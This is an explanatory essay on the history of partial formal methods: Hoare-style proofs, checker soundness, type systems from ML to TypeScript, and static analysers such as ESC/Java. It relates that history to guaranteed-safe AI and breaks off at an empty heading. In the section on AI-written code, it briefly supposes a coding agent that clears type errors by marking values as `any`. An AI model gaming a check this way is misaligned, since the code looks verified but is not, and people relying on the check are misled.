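# Lightweight formal methods in mainstream software and what they suggest for guaranteed-safe AI

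## Program proof, its cost, and the 1996 case for partial methods

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a program must do and checking that it does. The most demanding, a full proof of correctness, has stayed rare in ordinary software for more than fifty years. Several weaker checks, including programming languages' type systems, Facebook's error finder Infer, and Rust's memory-safety rules, became everyday tools after their designers promised less. That history bears on guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for giving quantitative, mathematically backed assurance that an AI system stays within a safety specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Would such an assurance also spread only in a weakened form, and if so, how much safety would remain?

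### Proving a three-line program

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces program proof to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in June 1949. Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, so that someone else could check the routine piece by piece, just as a long addition is easier to check when the column totals are written down. Robert Floyd arrived at the same idea in 1967 and attached the assertions to the arrows of a flowchart. Two years later, Hoare moved them into the text of the program in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*.

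Computer scientists now write the Floyd–Hoare triple as {P} c {Q}, where P is the precondition, c is a piece of code and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P holds before c runs, and c finishes, then Q holds afterwards.

The three-line program below swaps two numbers without a third variable, and the conditions in braces are its proof. The sign := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, and a and b are the starting values.

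```
{ x = a  and  y = b }
x := x + y
{ x - y = a  and  y = b }
y := x - y
{ x - y = b  and  y = a }
x := x - y
{ x = b  and  y = a }
```

Hoare's rule for assignment gives these conditions, working from the last line up. Whatever should be true of x after the line x := f must be true of f before it, so the condition above the line is the condition below it with x replaced by f. The goal after the last line is x = b and y = a. Replacing x with x − y gives x − y = b and y = a. For the middle line, replacing y with x − y gives x − (x − y) = b and x − y = a, which simplifies to y = b and x − y = a. For the top line, replacing x with x + y gives y = b and (x + y) − y = a, which simplifies to the precondition, x = a and y = b. Another rule joins triples when the postcondition of one is the precondition of the next, and this completes the proof for every pair of integers, which testing could never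 cover.

Proving a loop correct requires an invariant, a condition that remains true after each pass through the loop. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with a running count q and a remainder r, and its invariant is x = r + y × q. The program has four assignments and a loop test, but its formal proof takes twelve numbered lines, and Hoare called it "excessively tedious". The theorem holds even when y is zero and the program subtracts zero forever, because a triple guarantees a correct result only if the program terminates. To prove termination, Turing and Floyd both used a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease indefinitely.

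The proof of the swap program relies on (x + y) − y being equal to x, which is true of mathematical integers. A computer's integers have a largest value, and Hoare listed three things a machine may do when a sum exceeds it: halt, return the largest value, or wrap round to zero and carry on counting. Take a toy machine whose only integers are 0 to 3, and start with x = 2 and y = 3. If the machine wraps round, the three lines compute 1, 2 and 3, and the swap succeeds. If it returns the largest value, they compute 3, 0 and 3, and the 2 is lost. If it halts, the program never finishes and the triple holds vacuously. So a program with a correct proof can still fail on some hardware. Hoare acknowledged that the proof applies only where the compiler and the machine obey the axioms it uses. A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but goes unchecked.

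Hoare expected proof to prevail eventually because errors cost so much. He estimated that testing already took more than half the time of a typical project. But he thought proof would have to wait for considerably more powerful techniques, and that it would not be easy even then.

### What an automatic checker cannot do

The natural way to avoid the tedium of proof is to have a computer do the proving. Floyd already imagined that a programmer would label a program's entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and a second program would fill in and check the rest.

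A checker is sound for a property if every program it accepts has that property in every run, so it misses no errors of that kind. It is complete if it accepts every program that has the property, so it raises no false alarms, which are reports of errors that cannot happen in any run. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

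Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its number of lines.

A short argument in the same spirit covers one of the commonest programming errors. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of some data, a null pointer holds no address, and a program that dereferences a null pointer, that is, tries to fetch the data anyway, usually crashes. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will ever do this. Take any program that uses no pointers and add one line at its end that dereferences null. The enlarged program commits the error exactly when the original reaches its end. The checker would therefore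 reveal, for any such program, whether it ever finishes, and Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do that in general. (Real machines have finite memory, so in strict theory one could try every state. The number of states makes this a theoretical comfort.)

Rice himself remarked that special methods exist for particular cases. A checker can work within the limits of his theorem by restricting the language, giving up on some programs without an answer, or asking the programmer for help. Xie, Naik and colleagues pointed out in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (2005) that a few annotations can turn an undecidable problem into one that a computer solves in time proportional to the length of the program. But a checker that must answer for every program without help will make some errors, and its designers can only choose where it makes them.

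How often a checker errs depends partly on how much mathematics it can handle. Rushby (2007), in *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream*, gives the example of a program that divides by z + 2, where z = 3x + 6y − 1 and x and y are integers. The divisor is 3(x + 2y) + 1, which is always one more than a multiple of three and so never zero. A checker that can reason about integers accepts the division, but one that treats x and y as real numbers finds that x = −1/3, y = 0 makes the divisor zero and raises a false alarm.

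### Four ways to weaken a guarantee

A partial guarantee is an assurance weakened in at least one of four ways: it covers a narrower property, allows some errors to be missed, has escape hatches that let code bypass the checks, or holds only under certain assumptions or in a limited domain. A short C-style function can illustrate all four.

```
int city_length(int id) {
    User *u = find_user(id);   /* null if there is no such user */
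    return length(u->city);
}
```

The function looks up a user and returns the number of letters in the name of the user's city. u->city dereferences the pointer u, so an unknown id crashes the program. A full specification would define the correct result for every id, including unknown ids.

A narrower property drops most of that and requires only that the function never dereference null. A checker that is sound for this property rejects the function. The programmer adds a line that returns 0 when u is null, and the checker accepts it. The function is now guaranteed never to dereference null, but it can still be wrong in any other way. For example, the checker doesn't check whether 0 is a sensible answer or whether length counts accented letters properly.

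Suppose instead that find_user is in a library whose source code the checker cannot read. To stay sound, the checker would have to assume that any library call might return null, which would produce many false alarms. A checker that is allowed to miss errors assumes that the call won't return null and reports nothing. The program can still crash, so this is a missed error, meaning a real error of the kind the checker looks for but does not report.

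An escape hatch is a marked way to switch a check off for part of a program, and it leaves the decision to the programmer. A programmer who is certain that every id belongs to a real user can mark u as never null, and the checker accepts this. If the programmer is wrong, the program crashes just as it would have without the check. Unlike a silent omission, though, the mark stays in the code, where a reviewer can search for it.

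The remaining way is to prove the function safe under stated conditions, for example that every id comes from the table of registered users and that no other part of the program deletes a user between the two lines. Even a correct proof of this kind no longer shows that the function is safe once someone connects it to a form in which customers type their own id. Alternatively, a tool might check every possible table of up to five users, but no larger ones.

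Type checkers mostly keep soundness but give up completeness. They reject some programs that would never go wrong, such as one that adds a number to a word in a branch that no run ever reaches. Bug finders give up soundness, so they can miss errors. "Trading completeness for usability" is therefore a loose summary of the history of practical checkers. False alarms waste programmers' time, while missed errors affect the people who use the program.

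Giving up soundness is also far more common than the academic literature suggests. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by specialists in static analysis (checking a program's text for errors without running it), reports that its authors knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that does not deliberately make unsound choices. One reason is constructs such as JavaScript's eval, which runs a piece of text as code. A sound tool would have to assume that eval might do anything, and could then establish almost nothing about the program, so most tools treat eval as if it did nothing. The manifesto defends such choices as long as toolmakers disclose them, and proposes the word "soundy" for an analysis that is sound except for a known list of features. It is more critical of caveats such as "sound except for eval", which offer little assurance because very few large JavaScript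 programs avoid eval.

Xie and colleagues had weighed missed errors, computing time and users' time against one another. They expected unsound tools to spread first in almost every field, because soundness rules out so many designs. Sound tools would follow where soundness added almost no computing or user time, or where a single missed error could be catastrophic. By that reasoning, the stakes that motivate guaranteed-safe AI favour soundness even if it takes a lot of time, though not necessarily an unlimited amount.

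### Why full proof stayed rare

The best-known attack on program proof came ten years after Hoare's paper. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that the method's advocates had misunderstood where mathematical certainty comes from. Mathematicians come to believe a new proof as colleagues look for holes in it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. Errors can survive even this scrutiny. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. A proof about a program gets no such scrutiny, because it is extremely long and shallow and nobody wants to read it. The paper describes a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word VERIFIED, which the programmer could only take on faith.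 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought even this too hopeful, because any large human artefact has flaws and the verifier would therefore always report NOT VERIFIED.

The complaint about unreadable proofs has weakened the most. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, now check every step of a formal proof, so people can focus on the statement being proved instead of reading the proof.

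De Millo and colleagues still have a point about the specification. A customer's wants are informal and a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal and cannot be proved correct. Specifications of working systems are also very different from those of textbook algorithms. For example, the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Real specifications change daily or even hourly, and there is no guarantee that a proof for yesterday's version will help with today's. Programmers also revise the specification and the program to fit each other, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

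Leslie Lamport answered them that year in a *Letter to the Editor* and later granted that they had made some excellent observations. But he objected to the choice they offered between sensible engineering that ignores verification altogether and a wholly unrealistic view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he added that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of those. Most of the methods that later spread fall somewhere between the two.

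By 1996, program proof was still rarely used, yet the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent had not happened. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) cited an analysis of several thousand deaths that investigators had attributed to dependence on computers. Only ten or so were due to software errors, and most of those resulted from miscalculated doses in cancer radiotherapy. Telephone exchanges, meanwhile, ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code.

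Hoare's explanation was ordinary engineering: design reviews, severe testing, the steady removal of errors from products in use, and extensive over-engineering, such as routines that scan a system's data and reset any suspicious entry. He conjectured that some errors cause failures quickly and are soon fixed, while a far larger number hardly ever cause failures. Suppose customers report a hundred new errors a year, each so improbable that it should not recur for five thousand years. Then the system contains about half a million such errors, and correcting every one reported would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth. Hoare concluded that, past a certain point, everyone is better off leaving such errors alone.

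Leaving errors in place works as long as customers keep to their habits. But attackers look for the paths that nobody takes, and half a million dormant errors give them plenty to exploit. A count of deaths also leaves out stolen data and lost money. Hoare's evidence is therefore good against the 1970s predictions of disaster, but rather weaker as a case for not removing the errors.

He still saw value in proof. He thought it played only a small direct part in large-scale programming, but that the theory behind it had shaped how people write code. He counted strict type checking among the theory's triumphs, one that no programmer on a very large and constantly changing system would want to do without. The founder of the field thus named a narrow, automatic check that takes little effort as one of its main practical successes. He recommended that those still keen on proof apply it to the most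 critical parts of a system, such as the code that keeps simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other, where an obscure timing error can go undetected by every test for years and then cost millions.

Jackson and Wing's *Lightweight formal methods* (1996) argued for deliberately attempting less. In their view, many of the praised benefits of formal methods come from careful thinking, and one can think carefully about sets and functions without formal notation. Only formalisation, however, lets a machine analyse the result. Formalisation is therefore worthwhile only if analysis follows quickly and automatically, which costs at the time ruled out. The article judged, from decades of experience with interactive theorem proving, in which a person guides a program through a proof, that a proof usually costs about ten times as much as the specification it starts from. The specification alone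 was often more than a project could afford. The article gives no measurements for the factor of ten, but the exact figure matters little, because a project that cannot afford the specification cannot afford a proof at even twice the price.

Jackson and Wing proposed that formal methods be partial in four respects. A specification language should limit its expressive power so that tools can analyse specifications written in it; they thought it a mistake to treat Z, a popular notation of the time, as a general language for mathematics. A model should cover only those aspects of a system whose risks justify the expense, and its makers should know its purpose and limits before they start. The analysis should also be partial, because no analysis of an expressive language can be both sound and complete. Since most specifications contain errors anyway, Jackson and Wing would rather lose the ability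 to find proofs than the ability to find errors reliably. Finally, a large system needs several partial specifications and a way to check that they fit together. They left this last problem largely open and admitted that nobody understood it well.

They expected the objection that such analysis is just testing, because it can miss errors and report none. They replied that critics of testing focus on the wrong weakness. Testing cannot show that a program has no bugs, but its main problem in practice is that it is poor at finding the bugs that are there. It samples a tiny fraction of the cases, whereas a model checker, a tool that works through every state of a model, can check an enormous number of them.

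The swap program from earlier is a fair test of this reply. On a machine with 32-bit integers that stick at their largest value, roughly 4.3 billion, someone who tries a few hundred everyday numbers will see no failure. A tool that limits the integers to 0, 1, 2 and 3 and runs all sixteen starting pairs finds six failures immediately. If it had found none, the program could still fail on the full-sized machine, so the objection about the absence of errors stands, but it matters less than the critics supposed, at least for someone who wants to find errors early.

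Jackson and Wing's list only partly overlaps with the four ways to weaken a guarantee. Partial languages and models narrow the property or the domain, and partial analysis can miss errors. They don't mention escape hatches, although both type systems and Rust came to depend on them. They also had designs in mind more than finished code, and they still expected each project to write some specification of its own. Checks for null pointers or type errors spare programmers most of that work, because "never dereferences a null pointer" means the same thing for every program and the toolmaker can specify it once.

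Eleven years later Rushby reported that formal methods had begun to reach mainstream industry through highly automated static analysers that hide the logic from their users. Before that, many engineers had thought of formal methods as something to take up only if a professor or a regulator insisted. Rushby attributed the change partly to more modest goals, which Jackson and Wing had called for, but he gave as much credit to much better automation. Programs for solving logical formulas could by then handle millions of variables. Because the goals and the automation changed together, it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

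## Type systems from ML to TypeScript, 1978 to 2026

Strict type checking, which Hoare counted in 1996 among the triumphs of program theory, amounts to a small proof that a computer repeats every time someone builds the program. A type is a label, such as "number" or "list of words", for the kind of value an expression produces. A type system is a set of rules for working out an expression's type from the types of its parts. The proof establishes the same property for every program, that no operation will receive a value of the wrong kind, so programmers need not write their own specification.

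### Working out a type

Here are two typical rules, one for addition and one for a choice between two expressions. The colon means "has type", and the checker must establish the claims above each line before it may conclude the claim below.

```
e1 : number    e2 : number
--------------------------
     e1 + e2 : number

c : boolean    e1 : T    e2 : T
-------------------------------
   if c then e1 else e2 : T
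```

With these rules, the checker can show that `if true then 1 + 2 else 5` is a number. No rule gives a type to `1 + "two"`, so the checker rejects any program containing that expression. It also rejects `if true then 1 else "two"`, which would always produce 1, because the second rule requires both branches to have the same type. The rule causes such false alarms because it applies regardless of which branch will run.

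In the 1970s programmers had to choose between flexibility and checking. Lisp had no type discipline, so one procedure could handle lists of anything, but mistakes led to obscure bugs. ALGOL 68 caught such mistakes and ruled out the general procedures along with them. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, set out a way to have both, which he had built into ML, the programming language of an early proof assistant called Edinburgh LCF. His first example was a function that applies another function, f, to every item of a list. In slightly more readable notation:

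```
map(f, xs) = if isEmpty(xs) then []
             else cons(f(first(xs)), map(f, rest(xs)))
```

Here cons puts an item at the front of a list. The programmer has written no types at all, so the checker gives every name an unknown type and collects equations. isEmpty accepts only lists, so xs must be a list of items of some type A, and first(xs) is then an A. The program applies f to that item, so f must be a function from A to some type B. cons needs an item and a list of the same type, so map(f, rest(xs)) must be a list of B, and so must the whole second branch. The empty list can be a list of anything, so the first branch agrees. The answer is:

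```
map : (A → B) × list of A → list of B
```

The equations don't fix A or B, so map works for any two types. In `map(sqroot, map(length, words))`, the inner map turns words into integers and the outer one turns those integers into real numbers. If someone writes `map(length, map(length, words))`, the checker has to make "integer" equal "word", finds no solution, and rejects the program before it runs. The checker solves the equations by unification, a method from Robinson's work on automated proof. Milner learned only afterwards that Hindley had already applied it to types.

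### What "cannot go wrong" covers

Milner also proved the system sound, meaning that well-typed programs cannot, in Milner's phrase, "go wrong". He gave every expression a mathematical meaning and included a special value, *wrong*, for operations applied to the wrong kind of value, such as calling an integer as if it were a function. He gave *wrong* no type, then proved that an expression that passes the checker always evaluates to something of the expression's type, so the result cannot be *wrong*. The theorem covered a small language in which variables never change, and he warned that memory would make the theorem harder to extend.

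*A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994) made it much easier to extend soundness proofs to new language features by treating a running program as an expression that the machine rewrites step by step. Textbooks now split the soundness theorem into two parts. Preservation means that a step never changes an expression's type. Progress means that a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step. For example, (1 + 2) + 4 becomes 3 + 4 and then 7, and all three have the type number. A well-typed program never reaches an expression like `1 + "two"`, which is not a finished value and cannot take another step. *The Power of Syntax*, a short note on the paper, describes the earlier proofs as brittle and tuned to particular features, whereas this one kept its structure when the language gained mutable variables and new kinds of control flow.

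Type safety does not guarantee that a program finishes or gives the right answer. A program that loops forever can be well typed, because progress requires only that an unfinished program can take another step. A function that adds tax where it should subtract it also passes the type checker, because it takes numbers and returns a number. Division is more awkward, because 3 / 0 has type number but cannot take a step. The textbook chapter *Type Safety* gives two remedies. The type system could require a proof that every divisor is non-zero, but this would rule out too many good programs. More commonly, the running program tests the divisor and signals an error, and the progress theorem must then count a signalled error as an acceptable outcome.

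A soundness theorem rules out only the behaviors that a type system's designers list as going wrong, and they can shorten that list and still call the system sound.

Milner had a little evidence on how much false alarms hinder programmers. His checker rejects a function that uses one parameter to reverse both a list of numbers and a list of words, although the function would run without error, and he was unsure how burdensome such rejections were. At a referee's suggestion, he tried the general-purpose functions in a chapter of a programming textbook. After two kinds of modification, all of those he examined passed with the expected types. ML's checker had by then been in use for nearly two years, and he called it a valuable filter for a significant proportion of errors but gave no count.

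### Java moves a check to run time

Java, a far more widely used language, accepts the following lines. A ColoredPoint is a Point that also has a colour.

```
ColoredPoint[] coloured = new ColoredPoint[10];
Point[] points = coloured;
points[0] = new Point();    // fails when the program runs
```

The second line gives the same array another name and a more general type. Java allows this under a rule called covariance, because every ColoredPoint is a Point. This is harmless as long as the program only reads from the array. The compiler accepts the third line because it stores a Point in an array declared to hold Points, but the array is really one of ColoredPoints. If the store succeeded, code that used the name `coloured` could later try to read the colour of a plain Point. Oracle's Java specification therefore requires a run-time check whenever a program stores an object in such an array,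 and here the check fails with an ArrayStoreException.

Early Java had no generic types, and array covariance let one sorting routine handle arrays of every kind. C# inherited the rule, which one of its designers regretted. *Covariance and Contravariance in C#, Part 2* (2007) criticizes the rule because every store of an object in an array needs a potentially slow check, and because a bug the compiler could have caught shows up only when the program runs. If an exception counts as an acceptable outcome, the rule does not make Java unsound. It leaves memory as safe as before but weakens the guarantee to the programmer, since code that passed the type checker can still fail while a customer is using it.

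Java's designers chose that compromise knowingly, but *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) reported an unintended flaw that made both languages unsound. The flaw had been there since 2004, when Java gained generic types and Scala, a related language, was released. Amin and Tate wrote short programs that turn a value of any type into any other type without an explicit conversion.

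Their Java program declares a variable whose type makes sense only if some type Z lies between Integer and String, so that every Integer is a Z and every Z is a String. There is no such Z, so nobody could construct a proper value for the variable. But Java lets a variable of any class type hold null, and the program simply puts null there. The type checker reasons as if the variable's value were evidence that Z exists, concludes that every Integer is a String, and lets the program pass off the number 0 as a piece of text. (Hoare invented this kind of null and later called it his billion-dollar mistake.)

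When the program runs, it stops with an error before the false text can do any direct damage. The Java virtual machine, which runs compiled Java, does not use generic types, but it independently checks the type conversions in the compiled code. This older, simpler check catches the error that the more sophisticated check of generic types missed.

Researchers had formalised Java repeatedly in those twelve years and proved many of their models sound. But the full language is enormous, so they used small models, and an influential one omitted null for simplicity. Later researchers extended that model with the features that Amin and Tate exploited, but did not restore null. The proofs were correct for the models but did not cover Java itself. Scala's developers received a report of their version of the flaw in 2008 and deferred it. Amin and Tate suggest that anyone who proves a theorem about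 a simplified model should state which omitted features most threaten it, much as experimenters list threats to the validity of their results.

### TypeScript gives up soundness on purpose

JavaScript, the language of web pages, has no static types. GitHub's *TypeScript's rise in the AI era* (2025) reports that when Anders Hejlsberg started work on TypeScript in 2012, teams were shipping millions of lines of JavaScript with no help from the language once their systems became too complex to reason about. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript. Its designers listed a "provably correct" type system as a non-goal in their published design goals and sought a balance between correctness and productivity instead.

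The approach they borrowed, gradual typing, lets a programmer put types on some parts of a program and mark the rest with a special type, which TypeScript calls `any`. Gradual systems usually check a value at run time when it passes from unchecked code into checked code. Typed Racket, a typed version of the language Racket, does this, and *Are unsound type systems wrong?* (2018) notes that the checks slow programs down, especially in tight loops that cross the boundary repeatedly. TypeScript does no such checks. Its compiler erases every type and emits plain JavaScript, so text that arrives as `any` can end up in a variable typed as a number.

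A program without a single `any` can fail too:

```
const scores: number[] = [7, 9];
const mixed: (number | string)[] = scores;
mixed.push("ten");
for (const s of scores) console.log(s.toFixed(1));
```

The second line gives the list another name, under which it may hold numbers or text. The third adds the text "ten" to the list. The last prints each score to one decimal place, so the program prints 7.0 and 9.0 and then crashes, because text has no toFixed. TypeScript's checker accepts all four lines. It follows the same rule as Java's arrays, but without the run-time check. Java would have stopped at the bad store, but here the failure comes later and could be in a different file. If the last line added up the scores instead, the program would not crash. JavaScript's + operator joins numbers and text, so the total, which the checker treats as a number, would be the text "16ten".

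The safe rule is well known. According to the blog post *Explaining TS's handling of array variance checking*, TypeScript will probably never adopt it because too much existing code depends on the unsafe one.

*Understanding TypeScript* (Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen, 2014) explains that most users would be adding types to existing JavaScript, so the checker had to accept the patterns that popular libraries used, including some that are unsound. The TypeScript handbook's *Type Compatibility* page gives an example in which a program listens for mouse events with a function that handles only mouse events, although the library's declared type allows any event to be passed to it. The handbook calls this "Unsound, but useful and common". A sound checker would make the programmer add a conversion to each such function. TypeScript has since added an option that reports these cases.

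The decision to erase types also made adoption easy. As *TypeScript's type-independent output* (2016) explains, the compiler by default produces working JavaScript even from a program with type errors, because the output doesn't depend on the types. A team can therefore convert a large system gradually while still shipping it, and O'Reilly's *Unsoundness and the any Type* calls `any` the key to doing so. Programmers also got better editors, which can suggest code or rename something throughout a project. Bierman and colleagues considered these features as important as catching bugs.

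Bierman and colleagues wrote that TypeScript's type system was more than adequate for finding many bugs, but might not be good enough where precise guarantees matter, such as in security. They also showed that a deliberately unsound type system can still have a clear structure, by separating a core of TypeScript that they proved sound from the extra rules that break soundness. Along the way, they found unintended mistakes in the specification and the compiler.

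Soundness was technically feasible. Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues (2015), in *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript*, built a sound mode that combined stricter rules with some run-time checks and still produced ordinary JavaScript. Facebook's rival checker, Flow, aimed at soundness from the start. According to *JavaScript and Sound Types* (2024), TypeScript was by then the only real option for JavaScript developers who wanted static types. The same post cites the number of JavaScript packages that supported TypeScript, an advantage that grows with use regardless of the type system's merits, so Flow's decline can't simply be blamed on soundness.

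Google's language Dart also began with a type system that was unsound by design. *Type Unsoundness in Practice*, by Mezzetti, Møller and Strocco, reports that its designers wanted to catch some bugs without burdening programmers with spurious warnings. According to commenters discussing *The last days of my type checker for JavaScript*, Google introduced a new type system with Dart 2.0 in August 2018, and Dart now also enforces sound null checks. A language that starts with an unsound type system therefore need not keep it. Dart's designers had more freedom than TypeScript's, however, because they could change the language and the software that runs it together, while TypeScript's designers had committed to leaving JavaScript's behaviour alone and keeping no types at run time.

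### How many bugs types catch

In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr measured the benefit of type checking by testing the same code with and without types. They took 400 bugs that developers of public JavaScript projects had already fixed, went back to the code just before each fix, added type annotations by hand, and ran Flow and TypeScript to see whether either reported an error. This avoided comparing typed projects with untyped ones, which is a poor way to measure the benefit because the teams differ in much besides their type checkers.

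Each tool would have caught about 15 per cent of the 400 bugs, or some 60. In a sample of 400, chance alone could move that percentage by three or four points either way. The labelling also involved judgement. In *Case Study*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2016) had several people rate a random sample of 80 bugs for both tools, and the raters were unanimous on 138 of the 160 decisions.

The 15 per cent figure may be too low, because the study could count only bugs that had survived testing and review, not those a type checker would have caught while the programmer was still typing. The abstract of *To Type or not to Type* calls the method conservative for this reason. The figure may also be too high, because the people adding annotations knew the code contained a bug, whereas a hurried developer might have written `any`. An engineering manager quoted in the blog summary *To type or not to type* said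 they would adopt any change that cut checked-in bugs by 10 per cent overnight, unless it did something like double development time.

Flow and TypeScript did about equally well, although only Flow's designers aimed for soundness. Giving up soundness therefore seems to have made little difference to how many ordinary bugs a checker catches. Most of the remaining 85 per cent were probably beyond any ordinary type checker, because it has no information about what the program is for. But a checker that covers a narrow property can be extended to cover more. TypeScript 2.0, which added an optional check for null, caught some of the bugs that version 1.8 had missed.

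Larger studies of whole projects have been disputed and inconclusive. Ray and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*, compared 729 projects in 17 languages and associated static typing with somewhat fewer bug fixes. They described the effects as modest and said that factors such as project size mattered far more. Berger and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data and found serious errors in it. For example, some files counted as TypeScript were translations of on-screen text that also used the .ts extension. Only four of the eleven languages that the original study had linked to more or fewer bugs still showed a significant link, and those links were very small. Ray's team disputed the reanalysis. But even in the original figures, the effect on a project's total bug fixes is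 too small to justify adopting a type system on that basis, and Gao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence.

### TypeScript's spread, and code that AI writes

In August 2025 TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025) gives 2.63 million contributors, 66 per cent more than a year before and about 42,000 more than Python. Hejlsberg once thought it might attract a quarter of JavaScript programmers. The figure counts people, not lines of code, and doesn't show how strictly they use the type checker, since a project full of `any` counts as much as one without it.

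GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of code changes as developers build with AI agents, and treats compatibility with AI as an increasingly important reason for choosing a technology. Type checking suits agents because they can run the checker on their own code and repair the errors before anyone reads it. False alarms then waste the agent's time more than a programmer's. If agents lose the time that Xie and colleagues weighed against soundness, stricter checking should become easier to accept.

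The evidence so far is weaker than the argument. *TypeScript*, an online history of the language, cites a 2025 academic study for the figure that 94 per cent of compile errors in code from language models are type errors. This doesn't show what share of all faults type checking catches, because a compiler can report little besides type errors and faulty syntax, and language models seldom produce faulty syntax. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, of which 100 fail to compile and 300 compile but return wrong answers. Type errors could account for 94 of the 100 compile failures, and the compiler would still have missed 300 of the 400 faulty functions.

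An agent told to remove all type errors can also do so by marking the offending values as `any`. The program then passes the type checker but is no safer than before. Teams can configure their tools to reject new uses of `any`, but that rule would not catch the four lines about scores, which don't use it.

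## Static analysers that gave up finding every error, 1998 to 2010

A type checker can tell that an array index is a number, but usually not whether the number is too large for the array. Java checks this at run time, but C doesn't check it at all, so a bad index can silently overwrite other data. Between 1998 and 2010 several groups built static analysers to find errors like this before a program runs, and four of their tools show how different the designers' compromises could be.

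### Running a program on intervals

A program has too many possible runs to try one by one. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general way of covering them all at once. The analyser executes the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. A simple description is an interval, such as "0 to 9". The C fragment below copies array a into array b in reverse order. Each array has ten items, numbered 0 to 9.

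```
int i = 0, j = 10;
while (i < 10) {
    j = j - 1;
    b[j] = a[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyser looks for intervals that contain i and j every time the program reaches the loop test. At first i is 0 and j is 10. After one pass i is 1 and j is 9, and the analyser merges these values with the earlier ones.

| Stage | i at the loop test | j at the loop test |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival | 0 | 10 |
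| After one pass | 0 to 1 | 9 to 10 |
| After two passes | 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 |
| After widening | 0 or more | 10 or less |
| After narrowing | 0 to 10 | 10 or less |

If the analyser simply kept repeating the loop, the interval for i would stop growing at 0 to 10, because the loop body runs only when i is at most 9. The interval for j would keep growing, because the program never compares j with anything. The analyser therefore uses widening, which moves any bound that keeps changing to infinity. It then analyses the loop again without widening to recover some precision, a step called narrowing. This restores a finite upper bound for i but not for j.

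Inside the loop, i is between 0 and 9, so the analyser has proved that a[i] is safe in every run. For b[j], it has proved only that j is at most 9, so it warns that j might be negative. This is a false alarm, because in every real run i and j add up to 10 at the loop test, which keeps j from falling below 0. The analyser misses this because separate intervals for i and j cannot express a relation between the two variables. The analysis is sound because the intervals include every real run, but they also include runs that cannot happen, and some of those contain errors.

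Patrick Cousot's contribution to *Software Engineering and Formal Methods* describes the general remedy, which is to refine the abstraction until it can express the missing fact. Here the analyser could also keep bounds on the sum of two variables. It would then find that i + j is 10 at every loop test and drop the warning, but this would take more computation.

### ESC/Java and the price of annotations

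In *Extended Static Checking*, Detlefs, Leino and colleagues (1998) at the Systems Research Center, a laboratory of the computer maker Digital and later of Compaq, described a checker that relied on a theorem prover. Its successor for Java, ESC/Java, was meant to catch more errors than a type checker with far less effort than a full proof. *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino and colleagues, 2002) describes how ESC/Java turns each routine into a logical formula that is true if the routine cannot go wrong, and passes the formula to an automatic prover called Simplify. When Simplify fails to find a proof, it normally returns a situation in which the formula seems to be false, and ESC/Java turns this into a warning.

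ESC/Java checks one routine at a time and relies on annotations for what the other routines require and guarantee. Flanagan and colleagues demonstrate it on a 24-line class that stores a collection of integers and removes the smallest on request. The first run gives five warnings. The programmer then adds three annotations, which state that two arrays are never null and that the recorded size is never negative or greater than the length of the array holding the collection. The two remaining warnings identify real errors, a loop that runs one item past the end and a removal from an empty collection.

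Flanagan and colleagues did not consider soundness a requirement. The alternatives, code review and testing, are not sound either, and in their view a checker succeeds if the errors it finds justify the effort of running it and reading its output. By default, ESC/Java checks one pass through a loop and the loop test that follows, but does not check later passes. If the reversal program started j at 5 by mistake, its sixth pass would write to b[-1], and ESC/Java would not report the error.

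The sound alternative was to have programmers write loop invariants, which even experts found hard to get right. Flanagan and colleagues also tested extra passes on a large program of their own. Two passes took 20 per cent longer and produced one new warning of plausible interest, and five passes doubled the time without adding a genuine one. This is decent evidence that the shortcut missed few errors in code of that kind, although it comes from a single program that its developers had already tested.

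ESC/Java still required a lot of work. Programs needed roughly 40 to 100 annotations per thousand lines, and a programmer could annotate 300 to 600 lines of existing code an hour. Mark Lillibridge, one of the developers, spent about three weeks annotating some 30,000 lines, found about half a dozen errors, and judged that they had not been worth the time. The annotations remained useful afterwards, since checks of later changes caught another half dozen errors soon after they were introduced. But users complained about the annotations and about false alarms, and Flanagan and colleagues were unsure whether the tool's benefits justified the effort for mainstream programmers. Those users had been annotating finished programs, which takes more work than any other way of using the tool.

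### SLAM and the rules for Windows drivers

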